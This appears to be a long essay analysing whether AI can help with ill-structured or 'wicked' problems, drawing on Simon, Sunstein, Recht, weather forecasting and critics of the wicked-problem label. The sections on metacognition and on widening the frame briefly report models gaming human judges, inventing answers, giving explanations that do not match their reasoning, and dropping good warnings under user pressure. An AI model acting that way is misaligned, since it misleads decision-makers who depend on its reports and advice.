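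Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared these estimates with a rule that predicts the share of visits due to flu this week will be the same as in the most recent week on record. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 9 per cent, against 20 per cent for Google Flu Trends, and it did better in every year.

The comparison was slightly uneven, because the rule used recent counts of doctor visits while Google's system used searches. The rule's advantage also fades in longer-range forecasts. When other researchers forecast flu three to four weeks ahead, a neural network did best. More importantly, the rule and Google's system were both algorithms. Gigerenzer also reports a study of bail decisions in which a formula using only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court outperformed professional judges. His evidence favours simple algorithms over complex ones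 in unstable conditions, but it gives little support for replacing an algorithm with an experienced manager.

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the mathematics of machine learning. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Developers usually assume that the system will be used in the same environment it was trained in, and that this environment will not change. They may include chance events, but only of kinds they have thought of. The calculation therefore leaves out Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty.

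More training can make a system more fragile. Suppose a warehouse robot practises in a simulation where the floor is always dry. The longer it trains, the closer it gets to the highest speed at which it can corner on a dry floor, and the worse it will do when somebody spills a drink. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train". They contrast it with "diversify-and-filter", in which many different attempts run side by side and the world eliminates the ones that fail. Evolution works this way. Zebra mussels that crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks did very well in waters their ancestors had never lived in.

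The mussels are also a selected example, because we don't hear about the species that arrived in the same tanks and died. And a hospital or a bank can't tolerate evolution's rate of failure. But Lehman and colleagues are not sceptics about AI, and they see nothing to prevent developers from building "diversify-and-filter" into machine learning.

### Can a system get beyond its data?

Premise 1 is weaker for systems that can search, use tools and run experiments. A program that tests prices on a shopping website chooses which price to show next, records who buys, and revises its estimates, producing data that nobody had before. The haulage company could use a similar program to offer driverless delivery to twenty customers at different prices, and would then have information about demand that wasn't in any existing records.

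Felin and Holweg's best answer is that somebody still had to decide what to test. A program could probably have varied the Wrights' wing shapes and recorded the lift. Recognizing that wing shape was a better thing to study than the weight of birds would have been harder. They consider the ability to formulate problems a higher form of intelligence than the ability to solve them, and they see no sign of it in AI.

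They say in a footnote that their judgement covers past and current AI, and that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe. Felin and Sako relied partly on a set of visual puzzles on which people still did better than AI in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) has since reported a score of 97.5 per cent on the original set. But solving a new puzzle does not show that a system can decide which problem is worth solving.

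Researchers could test premise 4 more directly by training a language model only on texts from before 1900, giving it a list of questions that scientists then disputed, and asking it which experiments would be most worth running. If its choices were no better than those of an average scientist of the time, Felin and Holweg would have a stronger case. If it regularly picked the experiments that later proved important, premise 4 would be false.

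### Outcomes that depend on other people's reactions

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, takes his argument from an old dispute about central planning. After the First World War, as *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts, the economist Otto Neurath claimed that the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy. Ludwig von Mises disagreed, and Friedrich Hayek later joined him. Hayek argued that no planner could gather knowledge that millions of people hold in small pieces. In a 1964 essay he went further, and held that in a sufficiently complex system it is actually impossible to predict what will happen next. Sunstein thinks AI faces the same obstacle:

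1. Some outcomes depend on a vast number of facts, including how people react to one another.
2. To predict such an outcome, a forecaster needs data on nearly all of those facts.
3. Nobody can collect that data, however good the system that would analyse it.
4. Many high-stakes decisions depend on predicting such outcomes.
5. So people should not rely on an AI system's predictions when they make those decisions.

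For example, Sunstein says that no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would be elected president, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become famous. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) helps to explain why a small gap in the data can matter so much. Granovetter wrote about riots, but the model applies equally well to the haulage company. Suppose 100 shops might switch to driverless freight. One will switch at once, another when it sees one shop switch, another when it sees two, and so on up to 99. All 100 shops switch, one after another. But if the shop waiting for one other decides to wait for two, only the first shop switches, and the service has a single customer. The two groups differ only in how long one shop waits, and an ordinary survey would not detect that difference.

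The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of Sunstein's paper, describes his main empirical evidence, which comes from a research challenge. Using machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents, 160 teams tried to predict how the families would fare. Their models did "only slightly better" than chance. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, reported that even the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

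The result supports premise 3 for individual lives, at least with the methods and data the teams had in 2017, but it can't show that every future system will fail. Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. The limit he describes is therefore practical, and collecting more data may extend what AI can predict in some areas.

Premise 2 is too strong if a decision needs only a general prediction. Knight's champagne maker could plan without knowing which bottles would burst. Similarly, a forecaster who knew roughly how the 100 shops felt could not say whether 1 or 100 would switch, but could warn the company that both were possible. Sunstein allows that a powerful AI with enough data might give accurate ranges like this, but he expects that for some problems they would stay too wide to be very useful.

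The main difficulty with Sunstein's argument is that it applies equally to people. He says himself that no human could have predicted his examples either. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he argues that algorithms are likely to be more accurate than people in many settings, because they reduce both bias and random variation in judgement. Judges deciding on bail, for example, give too much weight to the current charge and the defendant's mugshot. If nobody can predict whether a market will take off, a board gains nothing by replacing the program's forecast with its chairman's. Hayek's point is a reason to distrust the forecast whoever makes it, and to look for a decision that doesn't depend on one.

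### Who may settle a disagreement about goals

Better forecasts would not end the two towns' dispute over the incinerator. Peter Levine (2026), in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, separates this kind of difficulty from a lack of knowledge. A large model might help with a school system's complexity, he suggests, but people would still have to choose what the schools are for, and someone would need the standing to make the choice. The argument from authority can be set out as follows:

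1. The people whom a decision affects disagree about what would count as success, and no further fact would settle it.
2. Any choice therefore puts some people's aims ahead of others'.
3. Whoever imposes the choice needs a kind of authority that accuracy does not provide, such as an election, a contract or consent.
4. An AI system has no such authority of its own.
5. So an AI system's answer cannot settle the matter, however capable the system becomes.

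Levine is more cautious than this. The claim that AI cannot choose values "in a legitimate way" came to him from ChatGPT, and what a chatbot outputs about its own standing is not much evidence. He thinks chatbots decline to resolve wicked problems only because their developers have so far chosen to make them do so. In his view, AI will be able to produce answers, and the danger is that people will accept them because they are instant, cheap and not obviously worse than anyone else's. People would then lose the value of making decisions for themselves, and many of the jobs that consist of making decisions.

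Levine's prediction about what people will accept is empirical, and he gives no data for it. Premise 1 is also partly empirical, since a survey could show whether people disagree, but whether any fact could settle their disagreement is a philosophical question. Levine considers the view that value questions have right answers, for instance that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare. If so, a computer might work out the answer. He doubts that good moral reasoning resembles an algorithm, but the argument could survive even if he were wrong, because an engineer who knows the fairest site for the incinerator still has no right to overrule the council.

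Premise 3 concerns authority, so greater capability does not answer it. A better reply is that people can delegate authority. Every ten years the United States divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states, which disagree about what is fair because each wants more. Since 1941 it has used a fixed formula to do this. The formula has no authority of its own, but Congress chose it and can replace it. An elected council could in principle treat an AI system's ranking of incinerator sites the same way.

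Levine likens AI to a social institution such as a market, a body of law or a scientific discipline, each of which follows rules to turn a huge number of human contributions into results. People already let such institutions settle hard questions. He suspects that AI's rules are worse than those of law or democracy, but admits he is biased and says others could contest this view.

Delegation is harder to defend when nobody examines what they have delegated. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that people often perform badly when they review the output of algorithms, and that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. Suppose the council approves a ranking of sites without asking how much weight the program gave to house prices and to children's health. Whoever set those weights has made the political choice, and the council's vote only makes it look official. The House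 formula avoids this because it is short, public and open to challenge.

The argument from authority has little to do with wildness, since it applies to the incinerator and not to the haulage company's depots. It also allows people to take advice from AI. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) notes that some medical tasks have no universally accepted solution because the answer depends on preferences. A patient choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects can ask an AI system about the likely effects of each treatment and still make the choice themselves.

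### Where Recht draws the line

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, proposes a boundary that draws on all of these concerns. His book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) is about "mathematical rationality", which means making decisions by optimising a number. He thinks it works where people can state an objective clearly, measure it and expect it to stay the same, and where those affected agree that a mathematical answer is good enough. Elsewhere he would rely on values and on expertise that nobody has formalised. He also wants people to keep the power to change the rules.

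A problem from the 1940s illustrates both the appeal of the method and its weakness. To find the cheapest healthy diet, let *c* be the price of a unit of each food and *x* the amount of it to eat, and make the total cost

Σ *c* × *x*, summed over all the foods,

as small as possible while supplying enough of every nutrient. A team working by hand spent 120 person-days on an early version. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht recalls that the best diet came out as flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk. George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving such problems, later tried to plan his own meals with a computer, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He could add a rule against vinegar, but only after he had seen the menu. The haulage company might need years to discover what it had left out of its depot plan.

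Chip design is one of the successes Recht cites. Henry Farrell explains in his review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, that engineers restricted themselves to standard components, which turned chip layout into a problem a computer could optimise. The faster chips then ran better optimisation programs. The engineers had changed the problem to suit the tool, which fits Dan Davies's reply in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*. Davies argues that someone who owns only a hammer is sensible to check which of their problems hammering would improve. Recht's conditions are therefore of limited use for testing problems as people first find them, because a good engineer may be able to make a problem meet them.

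Language models are a harder case. In a blog post about what the book left out, Recht describes them as products of mathematical rationality, which developers improve by optimising benchmark scores and users' preferences without understanding why the changes work. In the abstract of his May 2026 talk at the University of Chicago, he describes the results of such systems outside controlled settings as ranging "from brittle to absurd". But a model tuned on measurable tasks might still point out something that a board with unclear goals had overlooked. How often it would help the board in this way, and how often it would mislead it, are empirical questions that Recht's history of the technology cannot answer.

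## The case that AI can help with wild problems

Recht's boundary between tame and wild problems applies to a problem as it stands, but problems change as people learn more and get better tools. The optimistic view of AI is that if a problem is wild only because the available models aren't good enough, a better model can make it tame, and AI might help supply one.

### Simon's argument about structure

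Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave this view its classic form. An economist and one of the founders of AI research, he noticed that people define ill-structured problems only by what they lack, much as they call anything in the sky a UFO if they can't explain it. He listed six conditions for a well-structured problem:

1. The solver has a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
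2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. The solver can also represent anything it might learn along the way.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's account of how actions change that world is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

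The same problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another, because what is practicable depends on the solver. Simon called the boundary "vague and fluid". He thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, just ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

Simon considered even chess ill structured over a whole game, though well structured over a single move. No player can work out the best move, so a chess program maximises a rough score, makes a move it cannot take back, and recalculates when the opponent does something unexpected. Chess is still tame because its rules never change, so "ill structured" covers more problems than "wild" does.

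His main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a rough number of rooms, which leaves almost everything open, including whether to build in wood, concrete or ice. The architect does not try to list every possible house. "House" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind a heating system. Heating is a small enough problem to solve. In Simon's version, the system must keep the house at 70°F (21°C) when it is −5°F (−21°C) outside, a difference of 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose the walls and roof cover 4,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 units of heat an hour for each degree of difference. The heating must then supply

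0.1 × 4,000 × 75 = 30,000 units an hour.

A vague wish for a comfortable house has become a calculation. The architect then builds a model of the house, and the client sees it and asks for a 200-square-foot window. If glass loses ten times as much heat as wall, the window adds 0.9 × 200 × 75 = 13,500 units of heat loss. The heating system is now nearly a third too small, so the architect has to redo the heating design. At each moment the architect works on a well-structured problem, but memory, drawings and conversation keep changing it.

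Simon acknowledged that people who solve the parts of a problem separately tend to neglect the connections between them, that a later change can undo an earlier solution, and that some requirements never come to mind. The leaks in Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, were presumably unintended. Organisations handle the same difficulty by consulting specialists. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments helped to settle the final details and met at round-table conferences when their requirements clashed.

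He concluded that AI needed no fundamentally new mechanism to work on ill-structured problems. Early programs chiefly lacked a very large memory from which they could retrieve facts relevant to a problem. Language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, now provide something like this memory, though with errors. The psychologist Stephen Reed reviewed more than 40 years of later research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016). Reed supported the claim that the same principles apply to all problems, but found that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

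The haulage company could begin as the architect does. "Depot" brings to mind land, insurance, staff and a power supply, and an engineer can calculate how many lorries a site could charge overnight. But nobody can look up the demand for driverless freight the way the architect can look up how much heat a window loses. For facts that are in no one's memory, Simon's model is a robot that acts and revises its picture of the world when the result differs from its prediction. This works well if errors show up quickly and cost little. A warehouse robot finds out in a second that a box is heavier than expected, whereas the company might find out about demand only after building six depots. The argument that AI can help is therefore strongest where the relevant knowledge exists but is too scattered for one person to use, and weaker where the knowledge doesn't exist yet and the only way to get it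 is slow or expensive.

### How weather forecasting became tractable

The boundary between tame and wild problems has moved in weather forecasting. Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the laws of physics and the current state of the atmosphere. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) points out that this was audacious when there were no computers, few routine observations, and little idea among scientists of whether weather could be predicted. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the calculation by hand and published the result in 1922. He got a huge rise in air pressure for a day when the pressure had barely changed.

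A team in Princeton ran the first computer weather calculations in 1950, on past weather, and forecasters in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954. Computers became powerful enough to solve the full set of equations only in the 1970s. By 2015 forecasting centres were solving them every day at about half a billion points for each step forward in time.

Weather forecasting shows that Sunstein's obstacle, data that nobody can collect, is sometimes temporary. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* reports that one-week forecasts are now about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, used to be much worse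 than those for the northern. The two became almost equal after 1999, when forecasters found a better way to use satellite data.

Forecasters also learned to account for chaos by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and seeing how far the results spread. If 40 of 50 runs produce rain, rain is likely, and if the results vary widely, users know to be careful. Forecasts still have limits, which Bauer and colleagues put at hours to days for small-scale events and one to two weeks for severe weather. However, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts several weeks ahead increasingly beat the simple assumption that conditions will stay as they are.

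The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning system only in 2025, alongside those from its physics model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the new system's errors up to 15 days ahead are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables, although it tends to underestimate the intensity of tropical cyclones. The Centre trained the system on decades of past weather reconstructed with a physics model.

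Weather forecasting had advantages that many wild problems lack. The physics of weather was the same in 2015 as in 1900, and forecasting a storm does not change its course. Bauer and colleagues stress that forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, daily and worldwide, so they soon learn whether a change to the model has helped. The company's directors, by contrast, will make the depot decision once, in a market that may have changed by the time they know the result. AI is most likely to repeat the success of weather forecasting on problems that have a stable mechanism and frequent results and mainly lack data or computing power, though even then it may take a long time.

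### Systems that supervise their own reasoning

A more ambitious proposal is to build AI systems that recognise what kind of difficulty they face and choose a method to suit it. In the 2026 version of their paper on wise machines, Johnson and colleagues argue that human wisdom consists largely of this ability, and that AI systems are especially weak at it. Their seven kinds of intractability cover a wide range of cases:

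| Kind of difficulty | Why analysis fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Drivers' jobs against cheaper freight |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the chooser wants | Having a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them odds that aren't arbitrary | The market for driverless freight |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start become large ones | The weather on a particular day next spring |
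| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | House prices during the pandemic |
| Out of distribution | The case is far beyond past experience | Challenger's O-rings in freezing weather |
| Computationally explosive | The calculation would take infeasible resources | Perfect play in chess |

On this account, people cope with wild problems by working at two levels. At the lower level, they use strategies that produce an answer, such as rules of thumb, causal stories or formal calculations. At the higher level, which psychologists call metacognition, they supervise those strategies by looking for the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that give conflicting advice, and checking whether the result makes sense.

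Johnson and colleagues imagine a world-class cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his knowledge fits this unusual case, and accepts his view. Together these steps lead to a better diagnosis, though none of them is itself a diagnosis. In the haulage company, a growth forecast would be a lower-level strategy. Metacognition would include noticing that the forecast depends on a guess about regulation, and rejecting a plan for six depots because a slightly different guess would reverse it.

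Developers usually train a model by rewarding its output, so it may learn to give answers that please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, and then to carry it out. Trainers could instead ask for both the strategy and the answer, and reward the model only when the combination is right. Engineers could also add checkpoints where the model stops if its confidence is too low, or have separately trained models test one another's reasoning.

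They would start testing with the social dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. They would write new, detailed versions, since the originals might be in a model's training data, and have experts score the reasoning as well as the conclusion. They accept that no such test can replace experience in the real world, and they want developers to introduce these systems slowly.

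The paper sets out a research programme in an opinion article, with no new system or experiment. Its central prediction is that better metacognition would make AI more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and this rests mainly on an analogy with people. The experiments it cites have mixed results. Language models can sort mathematical problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step has helped. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" can lead it to produce evidence of its own possible errors and biases. But models often invent an answer when the right response is "I don't know", and their explanations may not match how they reached their conclusions. Most of these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better.

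Two parts of the plan are harder for wild problems than for tame ones. Engineers set the confidence threshold for the proposed checkpoints using past cases, so if conditions change, the system may be confidently wrong and never reach the threshold, for the same reason that a model's error bars leave out a closed bridge. Trainers also can reward the right strategy only if they know what it is. They can check the answer in mathematics, but with the depots they would have to reward whatever sounded wise to them, and a model might learn to sound humble without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

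### Using AI to widen the frame

In a more modest use of AI, people make the decision and ask the system what they have overlooked. It could list scenarios, suggest missing variables, forecast what would follow from a particular event, and set out the assumptions behind a plan. This avoids much of Felin and Holweg's objection, because the system only has to suggest an idea that a director will recognise as important and doesn't have to determine which idea is right.

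Recognising a missing variable is usually easier than thinking of it. Nobody at Fauriat's hospital had thought to monitor the severity of patients' disease, but if someone had asked a chatbot how patients in two districts might differ, it would very probably have listed severity. The reader would spend only a few seconds on each useless suggestion, and a good one might save the project.

Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* describes what a fuller tool might do. Elicit sells an AI research tool, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The post is based on an October 2025 talk in which Elicit's chief executive imagined asking a system what would happen if California tried to leave the United States. The system would restate the question in several precise ways, check them with the user, and lay out a tree of possible developments with a probability at each branch. An unfinished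 version of Elicit's product prompted the user to say which sources and outcomes mattered, then produced a table of scenarios with a quotation supporting each entry.

Conditional forecasts are useful because they show which assumption the result depends on most. Suppose the haulage company's directors think there is a 60 per cent chance that regulators will permit driverless freight within two years. The depots have a 50 per cent chance of paying for themselves if permission is granted, and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 per cent. For a director who puts the chance of permission at only 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 14 per cent. These figures are still guesses, but the board now knows that its disagreement is about the regulators, and it might decide to rent depots until they rule.

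Elicit's chief executive thinks existing technology could produce tools that analyse scenarios better than any person can, because people can look at so little of the evidence. He would eventually like a planning equivalent of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The comparison is too generous, because AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, and no one has a complete list of what a government or a rival haulier could do.

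He reports no test of whether such tools improve decisions. Researchers could run one with a few dozen companies about to enter new markets. Half would list their risks with an AI system, and the other half would spend the same amount of time doing so with an outside adviser. Two years later, independent judges would identify what had mattered most in each case and check whether it was on the company's list. The researchers would have to limit the length of the lists, since a list of 500 risks would include almost everything and be too long to be useful.

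### Longer lists with the same gap

A system can answer fluently within a frame and give no sign that the frame is wrong. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* illustrates this with an old puzzle, which asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Someone who treats this as a search will try one arrangement after another, and even an intact board can be covered in more than 12 million ways. But every domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. No arrangement can cover them all.

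The paper, which dates from February 2025, claims that AI models cannot switch from one approach to another in this way unless their designers have built in both. The puzzle cannot test this claim, because its solution is widely available online. Anyone can check the argument about colours in a minute, but the haulage company's directors would have no quick way to find out whether "Will insurers cover driverless lorries?" is a better question than "How fast will demand grow?"

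Simon warned that any problem solver tends to fit new information to the patterns it already has, so the world it perceives is tidier than the real one. A language model asked about driverless freight will draw heavily on what people have written about ordinary freight. Human consultants do the same, but if every freight company consults the same few models, they may all miss the same things.

AI can make a wild problem look tame, just as people can. Elicit's unfinished tool groups the scenarios it finds and filters the rows before the user sees the table. Each row is backed by a quotation, which is an advantage because the user can check whether the source supports the row. But the quotations are no evidence that the table is complete, and a board that sees a neat table with sources may stop looking for scenarios it leaves out.

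People can also get a system to withdraw a good warning. Elicit's chief executive complained that language models were easy to push around and would abandon their view when a user asked whether they had considered some argument. A director who already wants the depots could mention a promising conversation with one customer, see the estimated risk fall, and take the new figure to the board.

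## The case that the distinction is too unclear to use

Some philosophers and policy scholars doubt that people can tell a wild problem from a tame one, though people who argue about whether AI can help with wild problems usually assume they can. Most of these skeptics have written about "wicked", the oldest and most popular of the labels. Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), in *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"), count more than 90,000 articles on Google Scholar that use the term, for subjects as different as software design, urban poverty and climate change.

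Critics object that Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with a mistaken picture of science. They also object that the pair's criteria for wickedness are so vague that nearly every social problem meets them or almost none does, depending on how they are interpreted.

### An outdated picture of science

Rittel and Webber attacked a style of planning in which an expert defines a problem, lists the possible solutions and follows a procedure to find the best one. They thought this style had spread through American government in the 1960s. Arrhenius and Roussos accept that it may have deserved the criticism then, but say that real science is messier. Climate scientists, for example, have to decide how to model the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The question looks technical, but the answer affects later results that matter a great deal to politics.

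Rittel and Webber also thought that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. Arrhenius and Roussos reply by citing the field experiments on poverty for which Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. In one of these, the researchers chose some villages in Rajasthan at random to receive regular vaccination camps, and in half of those villages they also gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit. About 6 per cent of young children were fully immunised in villages with neither, 18 per cent in villages with camps, and 39 per cent in villages with camps and lentils. The experiment answered a useful question about one part of rural poverty, though it did not solve rural poverty itself.

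Several of the ten criteria look weaker in this light. Rittel and Webber said that nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, and that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Arrhenius and Roussos answer that every patient is unique too, but doctors still learn from one how to treat the next. San Francisco's engineers could learn a lot from Stockholm's underground railway, even though they could not build their own from Stockholm's drawings.

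*Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) also rejects the line between technical and social problems. After examining climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, it concludes that any policy problem can have wicked tendencies, however much scientific information people have. Arrhenius and Roussos, by contrast, think that far fewer problems may be wicked than people claim. These positions are closer than they look, because an experiment can show whether lentils raise vaccination rates but can't determine whether fracking is worth the disruption to a town.

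### Nearly every problem or almost none

After hearing Rittel speak, Churchman wrote that problems that are not wicked seemed confined to places of play, such as nursery school and academia. Arrhenius and Roussos think that five of the ten criteria probably hold for every problem in social policy. The political scientist Guy Peters, by contrast, counts a problem as wicked only if it meets all ten, plus two of his own. In *What Is so Wicked About Wicked Problems?* (2017), he calls the concept a fad and finds that many problems called wicked fail a strict test. For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), he and Mark Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who thought that few policy problems, if any, had all the attributes.

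A single decision can easily produce this disagreement. Suppose a council has 200 empty flats and 5,000 households on its waiting list. It is considering using a model to estimate each household's chance of becoming homeless within a year, and would offer the flats to the households at greatest risk. The table applies six of the ten criteria to this decision.

| Criterion | Strict reading | Loose reading |
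|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Not met: the council has said which risk to rank by | Met: some residents think years on the list should count instead |
| No rule for when to stop | Not met: the work ends when the flats have tenants | Met: analysts could go on improving the model for ever |
| No immediate or final test | Not met: in a year, officials can count who lost their homes | Met: effects on a child's schooling may take decades to appear |
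| Consequences nobody can undo | Not met: the council can drop the model next year | Met: nobody can give a family back a winter spent in a hostel |
| No complete list of solutions | Not met: every solution is a choice of 200 households from 5,000 | Met: the council could also build flats or subsidise rents |
| Essentially unique | Not met: many councils ration flats | Met: no other town has these applicants |

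The decision meets none of the six criteria on the strict reading and all of them on the loose one, though the flats, the applicants and the model are the same. Rittel and Webber could fairly answer that some of the loose entries change the question from how to share out 200 flats to how to house everyone, and that this is what they meant by a problem with no definitive formulation. But people can widen almost any problem in this way, as a mechanic would by asking why the town depends on cars instead of how to fix a tyre.

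It is also unclear how many criteria a problem has to meet. Arrhenius and Roussos cite a suggestion that Rittel and Webber meant the ten points as arguments against purely rational planning, and that later readers turned them into a definition. They also find it odd that the list never mentions political conflict, which later writers discuss so much.

Roberts's "wild" has a similar weakness because, as Munger complained in The Independent Review, it covers whatever is not tame. Munger adds that some of Roberts's examples seem to have little in common except being wild, which doesn't help someone classify a new case. Roberts comes closest to a definition when he describes a fork in the road where the right path isn't obvious and the choice defines who we become. That clearly covers having a child, but it's unclear whether it covers taking a job in another city for a year. Munger still likes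 the book and thinks the examples make the difference clear enough.

### Wildness as an excuse

The critics worry that, in practice, a vague label can take the place of an explanation. If the council's model leaves the wrong families without homes, an official can say that housing is a wild problem and that nobody could have known, even though the council could often have found out. The households ranked just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, except that one group got flats. Comparing them a year later would show whether a flat prevented homelessness for families at that level of risk, but an official who thinks evaluation is hopeless won't make the comparison.

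The label can also draw attention away from whoever caused the problem. Bacchi (2018) argues in *Troubling wicked problems* that treating issues such as obesity and climate change as given makes it harder to see how governing practices helped to produce them. A housing shortage may result from decisions about how many homes to build, and a council that calls it wicked may avoid discussing its part in those decisions. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that researchers also have an incentive to use the label, because "wicked" makes a problem sound serious enough to deserve a grant, while "tame" makes it sound dull.

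The label "wicked" may also lead officials to treat very different problems alike. A summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government attributes the lack of progress on wicked problems to a "one-size-fits-all" approach. A housing problem may be hard because people disagree about who deserves a flat, or because officials don't know why families lose their homes. These difficulties call for different responses, but officials can't tell from the label "wicked" which one they face.

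These are reasonable worries, but the critics offer little evidence of how often the label actually stops people from collecting evidence. Peters and Tarpey surveyed how experts see problems, not what officials do after naming them. People can also misuse the opposite label. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, think politics pulls towards neatly structured problems almost like gravity, and they cite a description of "dirty rotten strategies" that deliberately present an ill-structured problem as well structured. Munger, following Adam Smith, warns that clever people can use costs and benefits to excuse almost anything. In his view, someone who finds a wallet and starts estimating the chance of getting caught has already gone wrong. An official who wants to avoid blame can either call the housing problem too wild to evaluate or produce a precise score that nobody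 is allowed to question.

### Replacing the label with a profile

Several critics accept that problems differ but would drop the division into two classes. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, classify problems by how well people understand them and how the people involved relate to one another, then match types of problem to types of collaboration. They also think "solving" is the wrong standard for the hardest problems, and would ask whether people have made progress or are managing the problem better. By that standard, the council could succeed by halving the number of families in hostels, even if the waiting list never disappeared.

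The policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further and reject the concept altogether in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018). They replace it with "problematicity", which is mainly the political distance between the people questioning a problem. They think problematicity stays high only while people explicitly keep far apart, and that policy workers can reduce it by negotiating and breaking the problem into smaller questions with partial answers. In their later paper, they say wickedness is not a fixed property of some class of problems. A problem that looks unstructured now may look structured in ten years, until a surprise or a shift in power reopens it.

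That later paper describes four types of problem, which depend on how certain people are of the relevant knowledge and how far they agree about norms and values. Four of the cases already discussed fit it roughly as follows:

| | People largely agree on aims | People disagree on aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge is fairly certain** | Routing lorries | Siting the incinerator |
| **Knowledge is uncertain** | Building depots for driverless freight | Closing schools early in a pandemic |

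In *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) uses much the same four boxes to decide how developers should work. Tame problems need only standard AI practice. Where people disagree about values, developers should map the wider system and show the trade-offs between aims. Where knowledge is missing, they should explore possible futures and look for choices that hold up across them. Problems with both difficulties also need monitoring and systems that people can revise after deployment. This scheme is more useful to the haulage company than the word "wicked", because it points to a different remedy for each difficulty.

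A single score would lose much of this benefit. Arrhenius and Roussos report that researchers often measure wickedness by how far a problem meets the ten criteria. But two problems could each meet five criteria and have none in common, so a bitter argument about values and a market that nobody understands might both score five out of ten.

*Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends describing a problem with a profile of different forms of complexity, partly because simple typologies can misclassify problems. But the people who draw up profiles disagree about what to include. A framework that ANZSOG (2026) describes separates a system's complexity from divergence between the people involved, and counts differences in knowledge as part of that divergence. Hoppe and Turnbull keep knowledge separate from values. *Interpreting the Distinction between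 Wicked and Tame Problems* resists grading altogether, on the ground that wicked and tame are types of difficulty, not degrees of it.

### Clear cases

Another reply is that a vague distinction can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but people use the word without much trouble. Simon thought the boundary of well-structured problems was vague and still built a theory on it. Pérez-Ortiz gives a clear example of each kind of problem. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most electricity has a fixed aim, stable boundaries and a measurable result. Using AI to monitor biodiversity for conservation has contested aims, and the monitoring may change how people use land and how officials enforce the rules.

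This reply works against borderline cases, but Arrhenius and Roussos also object to ambiguity. Two people may agree that climate change is wicked when one means that countries disagree about who should pay and the other means that scientists can't predict how ice sheets will behave. Even in this clear case, they don't agree about what makes the problem wicked. Writers can fix this by saying which meaning they are using, and borderline cases then cause much less trouble.

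### Making a hard question precise

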